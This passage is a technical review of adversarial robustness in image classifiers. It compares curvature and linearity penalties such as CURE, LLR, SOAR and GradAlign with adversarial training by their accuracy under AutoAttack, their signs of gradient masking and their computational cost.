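Another experiment suggests that robustness depends on more than the size of the slope. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin Transformer with a penalty that makes the gradient of a class score large at the edges in an image and small in flat areas. Like GradAlign, the penalty uses a cosine and ignores the length of the gradient. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than 60% of what adversarial training achieved. GradAlign only penalizes differences in direction between gradients at nearby inputs, and a linear classifier has no such differences even when it is fragile. The edge penalty influences which pixels the network responds to, and in a linear classifier that choice determines how large a score it gets for a given slope.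 The penalty may also have reduced the slope indirectly.

### Networks built for low curvature

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) come closest to a direct comparison in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They noticed that robust networks have small gradients, and small gradients go with small Hessians, so the usual evidence, a small Hessian, doesn't show that a network is more linear. They therefore divided the largest curvature at an image by the length of the gradient there. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this normalized curvature unchanged.

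They proved that a network's normalized curvature is at most a sum over its layers, in which each layer's curvature is multiplied by the slopes of the layers up to it. To lower the normalized curvature, they replaced ReLU with a smooth function whose sharpness the network learns, limited how much each layer can stretch its input, and added a small penalty on the sharpness and the stretching. This penalty does not involve the training images, so it needs no input gradients. They also trained some networks with a penalty on the gradient norm instead, and others that combined that penalty with these changes.

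The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The attacks use PGD and limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel.

| Network | Slope | Normalized curvature | Clean | Attack of length 0.1 | Attack of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
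| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting the curvature to a quarter without reducing the slope gained about two points. Another low-curvature method, softplus activations with weight decay, also had a normalized curvature of 70 but gained almost nothing. The slope penalty gained more than 20 points. Once the slope was small, lowering the curvature helped more, adding 4.6 points at length 0.2 compared with 1.6 for the standard network. This agrees with the theorem behind CURE, where a smaller slope and a lower curvature reinforce each other.

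The original CURE experiments left open whether the method works by reducing the slope. In this comparison, CURE and the slope penalty have the same average slope and almost the same robust accuracy, although CURE has higher normalized curvature. CURE therefore seems to have worked mostly by making the loss less steep, at least here.

This evidence is limited because the attacks are very small. A perturbation of length 0.2 is about a ninth as long as an FGSM perturbation at 8/255. The benefit of adding low curvature to the slope penalty grew steadily with attack length, from 0.8 points at 0.05 to 4.6 at 0.2, so it could be considerably larger at the usual radius.

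The normalized measure also depends on slope. For the linear classifier with logistic loss, it equals p‖w‖, so a confident classifier with steep scores has a high normalized curvature even though its scores don't bend. Srinivas and colleagues give a related explanation for why the slope penalty lowered curvature in their networks. One part of the Hessian comes from the curvature of cross-entropy and depends directly on the slopes of the logits, and only the other part reflects bending in the network itself.

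Their theorem gives an upper limit on how much the loss can change, and the limit is lower when the slope and curvature are small. They call low curvature necessary for robustness, but the theorem doesn't show this. A network with high curvature loses the guarantee but could still be robust, for instance if its loss bends downward.

### Low-curvature activations in adversarial training

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla et al., 2021) varied the curvature of the activation function while training on ten-step PGD examples. It ranked smooth activations by curvature, measured as the largest second derivative, and found that networks with higher-curvature activations also had larger eigenvalues in the input Hessian. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The smooth activations are in order of decreasing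 curvature, and ReLU is included for comparison. The last column is for the checkpoint of each network that did best on held-out images.

| Activation | Robust accuracy, training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| GeLU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |

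Lower curvature shrinks the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU, but almost entirely by lowering robust accuracy on the training images. Robust accuracy on test images hardly changes, and ReLU has the highest single result. On CIFAR-100, however, SiLU finished at 24.3% and ReLU at 18.8%, because ReLU lost robustness late in training. When training stopped at the best point, the two were equal.

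They also trained with x · sigmoid(βx), which gets sharper as β rises. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 increased robust accuracy on test images from 45.2% to 50.6%, and the network with the sharpest activation was the most robust in this series. If low curvature alone protected a network, robust accuracy should have fallen as β rose. However, every network here was trained on strong attacks, which already flatten the loss and limit its slope. The experiment shows that extra smoothness adds little to such training, but it didn't test how much smoothness matters without attacked images.

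### Whether linearity is necessary to prevent collapse

Preventing catastrophic overfitting is a separate matter, because the FGSM examples control the slope and linearity only has to keep those examples accurate. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, a two-page study by Sivashankar and Selvam, found that high linearity may be enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255, with and without GradAlign, and tracked its gradient alignment and PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 test images.

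With GradAlign, linearity stayed high and robustness never dropped. Without it, robustness kept rising for a while after linearity had fallen considerably. Robustness then declined between roughly epochs 20 and 60, and recovered even though gradient alignment was close to zero. A penalty that makes the network's weight matrices closer to orthogonal gave a similar pattern.

The claim that linearity is sufficient agrees with most results for larger networks, although GradAlign has collapsed in some later comparisons. The claim that it isn't necessary is less well supported, because a ten-step gradient attack may miss damaging perturbations when gradients at neighboring points are nearly perpendicular. The recovered robustness could therefore be partly gradient masking. The network was also far smaller and less accurate than a ResNet-18, in which linearity and robustness fell together within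 one epoch.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The comparison by Srinivas and colleagues is nearly the right design, but it needs a larger radius and cleaner measures of slope and bending. Both should be measured on the margin between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. The margin between two linear logits is straight however steep it is, so slope and bending can vary independently. Bending should be measured as the largest linearity error that a search finds within 8/255, because curvature at the image is weak evidence of how the margin behaves at the edge of the radius.

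Researchers could then train a grid of networks with the same smooth architecture and no attacked images, using separate penalties for the margin's slope and its linearity error. They would adjust the penalty weights so that the networks in each row had the same slope relative to their margins but different amounts of bending. They would have to match the networks on test images, because a match on training images could easily fail to carry over. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, even in networks trained with the slope penalty.

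If only the slope matters, accuracy under AutoAttack should be about the same across each row. If curvature matters too, accuracy should fall as the linearity error rises, most clearly in the rows where the slope is small. A network with a steep but nearly straight margin would be the most informative test. If low curvature is protective in itself, this network should resist attacks better than an equally steep one with more curvature. Judging from the linear classifier, though, a single FGSM step would probably break it.

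## Do the reported accuracies hold under stronger attacks?

Developers usually test the robustness of their own networks with attacks they choose. The robust accuracy they measure is an upper limit, because a better attack may succeed where theirs failed. When other researchers attacked CURE and LLR, the reported accuracies fell by about three percentage points or not at all. The accuracy of SOAR, the second-order penalty of Ma and colleagues, fell by two-thirds.

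### How a penalty can hide adversarial examples

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes no prediction, but it can make the loss look flat. Suppose a linear two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 5 over the other, and the gradient of this lead with respect to the input has length 1. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss then has length 0.0067. If training multiplies the logits by 4, the lead becomes 20 and its gradient has length 4, but the length of the loss gradient drops to about 0.000000008. The curvature of the loss also almost vanishes, although the distance to the nearest adversarial example does not change.

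A penalty on slope or curvature can therefore fall almost to zero because the network has become more confident, without becoming more robust. Minimizing the ordinary loss also raises confidence. CURE's long step and LLR's search make this problem less likely because they can reach points where the network is less confident.

The same effect can make an attack fail. Once the lead reaches about 100, the gradient is too small to store in the usual number format and rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the input gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, but the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

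In another case, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained networks so that their input gradients would resemble natural images, and reported 15.5% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein retrained the network with the published code and measured 0.26%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks they ran, and the network kept 71.4% accuracy under it. A gradient-free attack therefore helps check for gradient masking, but is a poor test of robustness on its own.

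### CURE and LLR under independent attacks

Qin and colleagues measured 37.57% accuracy for a published CURE network under their multi-targeted attack, only 2.2 points below its 39.8% under a weaker 20-step attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier reported 41.4% for their larger CURE network under 20-step PGD, but that was probably a different network. It had 83.1% clean accuracy, while the one tested later had 80.8% and is listed in the comparison as a slightly narrower WideResNet.

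Croce and Hein provide a cleaner test, independent of both groups. They obtained two CURE networks with clean accuracies close to the published ones from the method's developers, and used the LLR network that its developers had released. The table compares these with adversarially trained networks of the time. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, except for TRADES, which was tested at 0.031, about 1% smaller.

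| Network | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 36.65% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11% | 41.4% | 41.72% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| LLR, WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% | 55.70% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| FGSM-RS, ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 46.06% | 45.90% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
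| PGD training, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD training stopped early, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 58% | 57.00% | 61.37% | 53.42% |

CURE lost 2.6 points of accuracy on the smaller network and 2.9 on the larger one. The adversarially trained networks lost between 2.9 and 4.6, and of the 49 networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested, 13 lost more than ten. CURE's original evaluation was therefore no more optimistic than was usual at the time. There is also little sign of gradient masking. Square Attack was less effective than the gradient attacks on both CURE networks, and the full AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only about three points more than the cross-entropy attack alone.

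CURE does make networks robust, but it still isn't "on par" with adversarial training. Its larger network is 5.5 points behind the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, slightly more than the 4.4 points in the original paper. Its smaller network is 9.5 points behind a ResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues trained with one-step attacks from a random start, and also has lower clean accuracy.

LLR was the only one of the 49 networks whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. The two figures differ by 0.03 points, or three test images. This reflects the original test as much as the network, because Qin and colleagues had already used an attack with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. If they had reported accuracy under a cross-entropy attack, as many other groups did, AutoAttack would probably have lowered their figure too, by about three points.

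They also expected weak and strong attacks to give similar results on LLR networks, because the loss is closer to linear. The independent tests don't show an unusual advantage for LLR. When Croce and Hein replaced an untargeted attack on the logits with one that tried nine wrong classes in turn, LLR lost 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 for TRADES, 1.8 for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and 3.4 for FGSM-RS.

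Even so, LLR was about as robust as the best adversarially trained networks of its time that used no extra data. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.6 points of both TRADES and early-stopped PGD training, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. The best network in the comparison, which used extra training images, reached 59.5% under AutoAttack.

The LLR result on ImageNet is less certain, because Croce and Hein tested only LLR's CIFAR-10 network. They did attack an adversarially trained ImageNet network at 4/255, and its accuracy fell from 32.0% to 27.7% when they switched from untargeted to targeted attacks. A similar drop would take LLR from 47.0%, measured with an untargeted attack, to about 43%. The adversarially trained network in the LLR comparison would probably drop as well, so it's hard to say how much of LLR's 7.3-point lead would remain.

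Adversarial training has since moved far ahead of CURE and LLR on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy in 2024, 21 points above LLR, using the TRADES loss without a curvature or linearity penalty. They also used a much larger network and vast numbers of generated training images, so the gap doesn't reflect the training method alone.

### GradAlign under AutoAttack

GradAlign also acts on input gradients, so it could mask them. To check this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on their own CIFAR-10 networks and compared GradAlign with FGSM-RS, which has no gradient penalty.

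| Training method and radius | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, 8/255 | 45.10% | 42.80% | 2.3 |
| FGSM + GradAlign, 8/255 | 47.58% | 44.54% | 3.0 |
| FGSM + GradAlign, 16/255 | 28.88% | 20.56% | 8.3 |

At 8/255, GradAlign and FGSM-RS lose nearly the same amount of accuracy, and GradAlign's lead shrinks only from 2.5 points to 1.7. If GradAlign had raised accuracy mainly by making gradients less useful to the attacker, its accuracy should have dropped much more than FGSM-RS's. The penalty therefore seems to add little or no masking. Similar drops can't rule out masking that both networks share, but both drops are typical of adversarially trained networks at this radius, so severe masking is unlikely in either.

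The drop at 16/255 is much larger. Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified almost three in ten of the images it had classified correctly under PGD-50-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe this as the same tendency, but give no AutoAttack result for another method at this radius.

Results from two papers suggest that the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy comes from the large radius, not the gradient penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with ten-step PGD and no gradient penalty, and measured 33.2% accuracy at 16/255 under PGD-50-10. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the same architecture in the same way, also for 30 epochs, and measured 24.8% under AutoAttack. The difference is about 8 points, so PGD scores at large radii probably overstate the robustness of all these methods by a similar amount.

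### SOAR's bound on the worst loss

Like CURE, SOAR was originally meant to replace adversarial training with a penalty. Ma and colleagues first showed that this works exactly for a simple linear regression model with many inputs, of which only the first varies in the data. Without the penalty, training never changes the weights on the other inputs, so they stay at their random starting values. The model predicts perfectly, but an attacker who alters those inputs can cause a large error. Because the loss is the squared error, a second-order expansion is exact, and a penalty built from it equals the increase in loss that the attack causes. Minimizing this penalty drives the weights on those inputs to zero.

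For a neural network, the expansion is only an approximation. With input gradient g and Hessian H, the attacker's problem is to find the perturbation δ that maximizes

L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

within the pixel limit. SOAR combines slope and curvature in a single matrix M, which consists of H with g added as an extra row and column and a 1 in the corner. If δ′ is δ with a 1 added at the end, the expression becomes L(x) + ½ δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½. Ma and colleagues bound its maximum in four steps:

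1. Finding the worst δ within a limit on each pixel is NP-hard, so they allow every δ of Euclidean length up to √d · ε. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this length is 1.74.
2. The squared length of δ′ is then at most dε² + 1, or about 4.02.
3. The product δ′ᵀMδ′ is at most this squared length times the largest absolute eigenvalue of M, which is no greater than the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of M.
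4. They estimate this square root by the average length of Mz, where z is a random vector with standard normal entries.

The resulting penalty is ½(dε² + 1) times the length of Mz, minus a constant. In practice, they draw one random z for each image and estimate Hz from the difference between two gradients, as CURE does.

The bound is loose because the first step allows far more perturbations than an attacker can use. At the end of SOAR training, PGD could raise the loss to 7.0 within the pixel limit but to 20.2 within the larger region allowed by that step. The fourth step can instead make the penalty too small, because the average length of Mz can be less than the quantity it is meant to estimate, by about 20% if one eigenvalue of M dominates. The penalty is therefore not strictly an upper bound, even when the quadratic approximation is exact.

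SOAR's penalty could easily miss curvature that matters for perturbations of size 8/255, because it compares gradients at points only 0.01 apart, in a random direction. CURE uses a step 150 times longer, in a direction expected to have high curvature.

### Why the random start failed

As the logistic regression example showed, a confident classifier has almost no slope or curvature at the unaltered image, so Ma and colleagues tried computing the penalty at other points. They tested each version with PGD and with a transfer attack, which doesn't need the defended network's gradients because it uses altered images made to fool a separate, undefended network.

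| Where SOAR computes the penalty | Average confidence | Clean | PGD-20 | Transferred PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the image | 99.99% | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| At a random point nearby | 99.98% | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| After one attack step | 97.71% | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

The first two networks look almost invulnerable under PGD, but images made for a different network fool them more than 90% of the time. This is a clear case of gradient masking. A random start did not fix it because the network was still 99.98% confident on randomly altered images, so the penalty was as ineffective there as at the original image.

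The third version, which became the final method, moves each image to a random point within half the radius, takes one gradient step of half the radius and clips the result. The penalty then covers the other half of the radius. SOAR also computes the ordinary loss at the altered image, so it trains on attacked images, although it was meant to make that unnecessary.

The attack step greatly improved accuracy on transferred images. But the final network was still 97.7% confident on average, close to 98.1% for an ordinary network and far above 70.3% for an adversarially trained one. This high confidence should have been a warning that attacks based on cross-entropy might still work poorly.

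### SOAR under PGD and AutoAttack

Ma and colleagues compared SOAR with other methods on a small network, ResNet-10. They had removed its batch normalization because SOAR brought no meaningful robustness to the network with batch normalization. They also tested a first-order version of their penalty, which uses only the slope. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

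| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | Slope penalty | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64% | 75.61% | 65.84% | 87.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.86% | 45.38% | 32.28% | 56.06% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 42.17% | 45.16% | 31.89% | 54.69% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 41.57% | 44.69% | 31.15% | 53.40% |
| Square Attack | 47.84% | 46.16% | 35.92% | 35.94% |
| FAB | 39.68% | 40.64% | 27.92% | 20.22% |
| Auto-PGD, logits ratio | 38.99% | 40.27% | 27.56% | 18.25% |

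SOAR leads by a wide margin under every attack that maximizes cross-entropy, and even 1,000 steps of PGD barely change its accuracy. Under the strongest attack, which uses the difference of logits ratio, its accuracy is only 18.25%, less than half that of PGD training, and its accuracy under the full AutoAttack can be no higher. Ma and colleagues had concluded from PGD results that the first-order penalty alone was insufficient, but adding curvature made the network less robust to the difference of logits ratio attack.

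SOAR also did well at first against a gradient-free attack. Under SimBA, which uses only the network's output probabilities, it kept 68.57% accuracy, compared with 47.27% for PGD training. But Square Attack, which also needs no gradients, lowered SOAR's accuracy to 35.94%. Gradient-free attacks vary in strength, so the failure of one is weak evidence against gradient masking.

SOAR holds up better when the attacker has a smaller radius.

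| Radius | SOAR, cross-entropy attack | SOAR, logits-ratio attack | PGD training, logits-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 63.87% | 52.64% | 60.11% |
| 6/255 | 58.34% | 33.22% | 49.65% |
| 8/255 | 53.40% | 18.25% | 38.99% |

The contrast is greater for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. At a maximum length of 1.74, SOAR's accuracy was 51.37% under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD and 0.97% under the logits-ratio version.

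Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to attacks that use cross-entropy, that it may rely partly on gradient masking, or that its approximation may be accurate only at small radii. The first two explanations are hard to separate. The logits ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so an attack that uses it should work on an overconfident network even if one that uses cross-entropy fails. SOAR's high confidence is consistent with this. Dividing SOAR's logits by a constant and running PGD again, as Croce and Hein did with the network of Atzmon and colleagues, would test directly for overconfidence. If accuracy fell toward 18%, overconfidence would explain most of the difference.

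The results by radius are compatible with the third explanation, but SOAR trails PGD training by 7.5 points even at 4/255. A poor approximation could explain why the network is vulnerable at 8/255, but not why cross-entropy attacks miss so many of the adversarial examples that other attacks find.

Ma and colleagues argue that SOAR is not a failed defense, because a network that only masked its gradients would have no robustness to gradient-free attacks. SOAR is much more robust than an ordinary network, whose accuracy under PGD is close to zero, but on CIFAR-10 it failed as an alternative to adversarial training. Its SVHN accuracy of 59.0% under PGD-20, compared with 48.9% for TRADES, needs the same caution because it comes from the same kind of attack.

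Comparisons based on PGD can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues listed SOAR at 56.1%, ahead of the published figures of 54.2% for LLR and 41.4% for CURE. Under AutoAttack, LLR ranks first, CURE second and SOAR last, although the networks differ in size. A gradient penalty can still work under AutoAttack. A model that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with one kept 51.6% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255.

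### Guarantees from curvature bounds

A proof can guarantee a minimum accuracy against every attack within a given radius, which testing with attacks cannot do. Croce and Hein tested a network for recognizing handwritten digits whose developers had proved that it would keep at least 93.32% accuracy at a radius of 0.3. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so no future attack at that radius can lower it by more than another 0.64 percentage points.

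CURE, LLR and SOAR offer no such guarantee because they measure the loss at only a few points around each image. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, instead prove an upper limit on curvature that holds everywhere. Let m be the correct logit's lead over a wrong one at the image, s the length of that lead's gradient, and K the proven limit on how fast the gradient can change. No perturbation shorter than

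( √(s² + 2Km) − s ) / K

can then make the wrong logit overtake the correct one. The certified radius is the smallest such value over all wrong classes.

The formula has the same form as the lower bound in CURE's theorem, with K in place of the curvature at the image. With a lead of 1, a slope of 1 and a K of 4, the certified radius is again 0.5.

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 is small by the usual standard. On CIFAR-10, it guarantees safety only against changes of up to 2.3/255 per pixel value, and a guarantee at 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. Even with no curvature, a lead and slope of 1 give a radius of only 1, or 4.6/255, so reaching 8/255 also requires a larger lead or a smaller slope. Entesari and colleagues also give a version of the formula for pixel limits, which avoids this conversion but needs a matching bound on curvature.

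Finding a useful K is the main difficulty. Entesari and colleagues build it up layer by layer. If the inner part of a network has a slope of at most a and the outer part a slope of at most b, then for Euclidean length

curvature of the whole ≤ b · (curvature of the inner part) + a² · (curvature of the outer part)

If every layer has a slope of at most 2 and a curvature of at most 1, the bound is 6 for two layers, 28 for three and 120 for four. At 120, the certified radius in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.12, which covers a change of about half a brightness level per pixel. If every layer's slope is at most 1 instead, the bound for four layers is 4. Certification therefore works best on networks designed to have small slopes in every layer.

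The method also needs smooth activations such as tanh, so it doesn't apply to standard ReLU networks. To tighten the bound, Entesari and colleagues measure changes only from the given image, not between every pair of points. For tanh at an input of 2, this lowers the limit on the slope from 1 to 0.582. They can also add the bound to the training loss to lower the network's curvature.

A simpler certificate divides the lead by a proven limit on its slope. If that limit is 2.5, a lead of 1 gives a radius of 0.4. If the slope at the image is 1, the curvature certificate gives a larger radius only when K, the proven bound on curvature, is below 7.5. Low curvature therefore helps certification only when the proven bound is also low, and a network's actual curvature can easily be much lower than any bound we can prove.

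The same bound can also prove that an adversarial example exists. With a lead of 1, a slope of 3 and a K of 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.28 changes the label, but some perturbation of length 0.5 or slightly more must change it. If the slope is too small compared with the curvature bound, the calculation for the upper limit has no solution, and the bound gives only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

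## Do these methods save computation at equal robustness?

A saving in computation matters little if the network ends up less robust, or if a shorter form of adversarial training would have worked as well. Most of the savings claimed for these penalties are relative to adversarial training with ten or more attack steps, which is easier to improve on than training with one or two steps.

### Computation per update

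Teymourian and colleagues count each method's passes through the network per weight update. They list three forward and two backward passes each for GradAlign and ELLE, and three of each for two-step PGD training (PGD-2), which would make the two penalties slightly faster. However, they note that their count ignores batch size and the computational graph, so it leaves out the work of double backpropagation. ELLE's three extra points seem to count as a single pass because software can run them together as one large batch.

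Counting computation in the units that Bartoldson and colleagues used for adversarial training gives a more realistic estimate. A forward pass takes 1 unit and an input gradient takes 1 more. The weight update takes 2 units for each forward pass it backpropagates through. If the penalty contains an input gradient, the update must also backpropagate through the pass that computed that gradient, which adds roughly 2 units per gradient.

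| Method | Forward passes | Input gradients | Gradients differentiated again | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 23 |
| CURE | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| LLR, 2 search steps | 4 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| LLR, 10 search steps | 12 | 11 | 1 | 29 |
| GradAlign with FGSM | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| ELLE with FGSM | 5 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

These totals estimate arithmetic, not running time, but GradAlign's total is three times that of FGSM, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the same threefold slowdown on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. They found about the same slowdown on ImageNet, where they also had to use smaller batches to fit the penalty into memory. Plain FGSM training didn't collapse on ImageNet, so the extra time brought no benefit.

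By this estimate, CURE takes about half as much computation as PGD-10. This saving is much smaller than the CURE developers' count of backward passes suggests. LLR takes 6 units more than adversarial training for the same number of steps, so it saves computation only if it needs fewer steps.

### LLR's fivefold saving on ImageNet

Qin and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on 128 Google TPUv3 cores. At a radius of 4/255, LLR took 7 hours for 110 epochs and adversarial training took 36 hours, a ratio of 5.1. LLR searched for the worst linearity error in 2 steps, while adversarial training used 30 attack steps. By the estimate above, LLR takes 13 units and adversarial training takes 63, a ratio of 4.8. The difference in steps therefore accounts for nearly all of the saving.

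LLR was also the more robust of the two, so it clearly beat this baseline. But adversarial training may not have needed 30 steps. In the group's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained with 4 steps was almost as robust as one trained with 16. Four-step training takes 11 units, slightly less than LLR with two search steps.

Qin and colleagues write that adversarial training on ImageNet often needs many steps to avoid gradient masking, but later results suggest that a few can be enough, at least at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer with only three PGD steps, which takes 9 units, and it kept 56.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their network and training recipe were more modern, so we can't infer how a ResNet-152 would have done with three steps in 2019. Still, the result makes the 30-step baseline behind the fivefold figure look wasteful.

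At 16/255, LLR used 10 search steps, while adversarial training again used 30 attack steps. This gives an estimated saving of a little over twofold per update, but LLR was no more robust than adversarial training and had much lower clean accuracy.

LLR probably saved no computation on CIFAR-10. Its main results there used 10 search steps for the smaller network and 15 for the larger one. Fifteen steps take 39 units per update, 1.7 times as much as PGD-10. The abstract's claim that LLR trains significantly faster mentions both datasets, but the paper reports training times only for ImageNet.

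Shortening the search on CIFAR-10 reduces robustness. With the linearity penalty alone, the two-step network was about five points less robust under the multi-targeted attack than the same architecture in another experiment, which presumably used the usual ten steps. The two-step network had higher clean accuracy, however.

### The dispute over two-step adversarial training

Qin and colleagues argue that adversarial training can't just take fewer steps, because their two-step version had 0% accuracy under strong attack. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks trained with two-step PGD (PGD-2) averaged 48.43% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five seeds.

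Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest several reasons for the difference. They trained for 30 epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, which can act like stopping early, before a collapse. The LLR group trained for 110 epochs and kept the learning rate high until epoch 100. It also computed the attack with Adam, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion took ordinary steps along the sign of the gradient.

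The size of the steps and the starting point matter too:

| Start of the PGD-2 attack | Step size | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 4/255 | 45.1% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 48.1% |
| The image | 4/255 | 48.4% |

None of these three versions collapsed, so the step size alone is unlikely to explain the 0%. Nobody has changed the LLR group's settings one at a time to find the cause. Still, the result shows that two-step training can work at 8/255, so the 0% baseline understates its robustness.

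Andriushchenko and Flammarion also say that PGD-2 outperforms two-step LLR, with 48.43% accuracy under attack against 44.50%, although the LLR network was larger. But they tested PGD-2 using PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts on 1,000 images, while the LLR figure comes from the stronger multi-targeted attack. They reply that the two kinds of attack differ by only about one point on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The difference was larger for a network that the LLR group trained adversarially, whose accuracy fell from 54.0% to 48.8% when the group switched from an untargeted to the multi-targeted attack. A drop of that size would put PGD-2 slightly below two-step LLR.

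The AutoAttack results of Teymourian and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because AutoAttack and the multi-targeted attack gave almost the same accuracy on the main LLR network. Their PGD-2 networks kept 42.3% accuracy with a PreActResNet-18 and 42.7% with a WideResNet-28-10, which is wider than the network used for two-step LLR. They used a random start with steps of 4/255, the weakest version in the table above, so a better choice might add a few points. Two-step LLR is therefore about as robust as PGD-2, possibly slightly more so, and has higher clean accuracy. But PGD-2 takes about half the computation per update, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed 30 epochs instead of 110.

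### PGD-2 against GradAlign and ELLE

PGD-2 is also a strong baseline for the penalties that support one-step training. Teymourian and colleagues trained all of these methods in the same setup at 8/255. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack and the units per update estimated above.

| Method | Units | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
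|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 7 | 42.3% | 42.7% | 20.7% | 22.3% |
| ELLE | 14 | 40.6% | 16.9% | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| GradAlign | 15 | 42.5% | 43.6% | 20.7% | 7.7% |
| PGD-10 | 23 | 46.2% | 47.2% | 22.9% | 25.2% |

Where GradAlign was stable, it was within a point of PGD-2 and took about twice the computation. On the WideResNet, GradAlign became unreliable on CIFAR-100, and ELLE failed on both datasets. The group kept each method's penalty weight fixed, so tuning might have prevented some of these failures. They found that ELLE's recommended weights often made the loss overflow on WideResNets.

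The case for the penalties is stronger at larger radii, where PGD-2 also collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the two methods separately and together, again using PGD-50-10.

| Dataset and radius | PGD-2 | FGSM + GradAlign | PGD-2 + GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.4% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 9.9% | 28.9% | 29.8% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 47.3% | 42.1% | 47.0% |
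| SVHN, 12/255 | 14.3% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

At 8/255, PGD-2 is more robust than GradAlign and takes less computation. At the larger radii, PGD-2's accuracy varied by 13 to 14 points between seeds because some runs collapsed, and GradAlign did much better. These results don't show that GradAlign's penalty is the remedy that needs the least computation. Adversarial training with three to five steps would take 9 to 13 units, less than GradAlign, but the comparison includes nothing between two and ten steps.

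### CURE against one-step training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared CURE with FGSM-RS, the one-step method with a random start. On CIFAR-10, CURE's published robust accuracy was 36.3% with a ResNet-18, while their own FGSM-RS networks, which were PreAct ResNet-18s, reached 45.1%. CURE's figure was lower even though it came from a weaker attack, with 20 PGD steps and one start rather than 50 steps and ten starts. Croce and Hein also found a gap when they tested both methods with AutoAttack, measuring 33.7% for CURE's ResNet-18 and 43.2% for an FGSM-RS ResNet-18. CURE's larger WideResNet reached 38.5%, still below the FGSM-RS ResNet-18.

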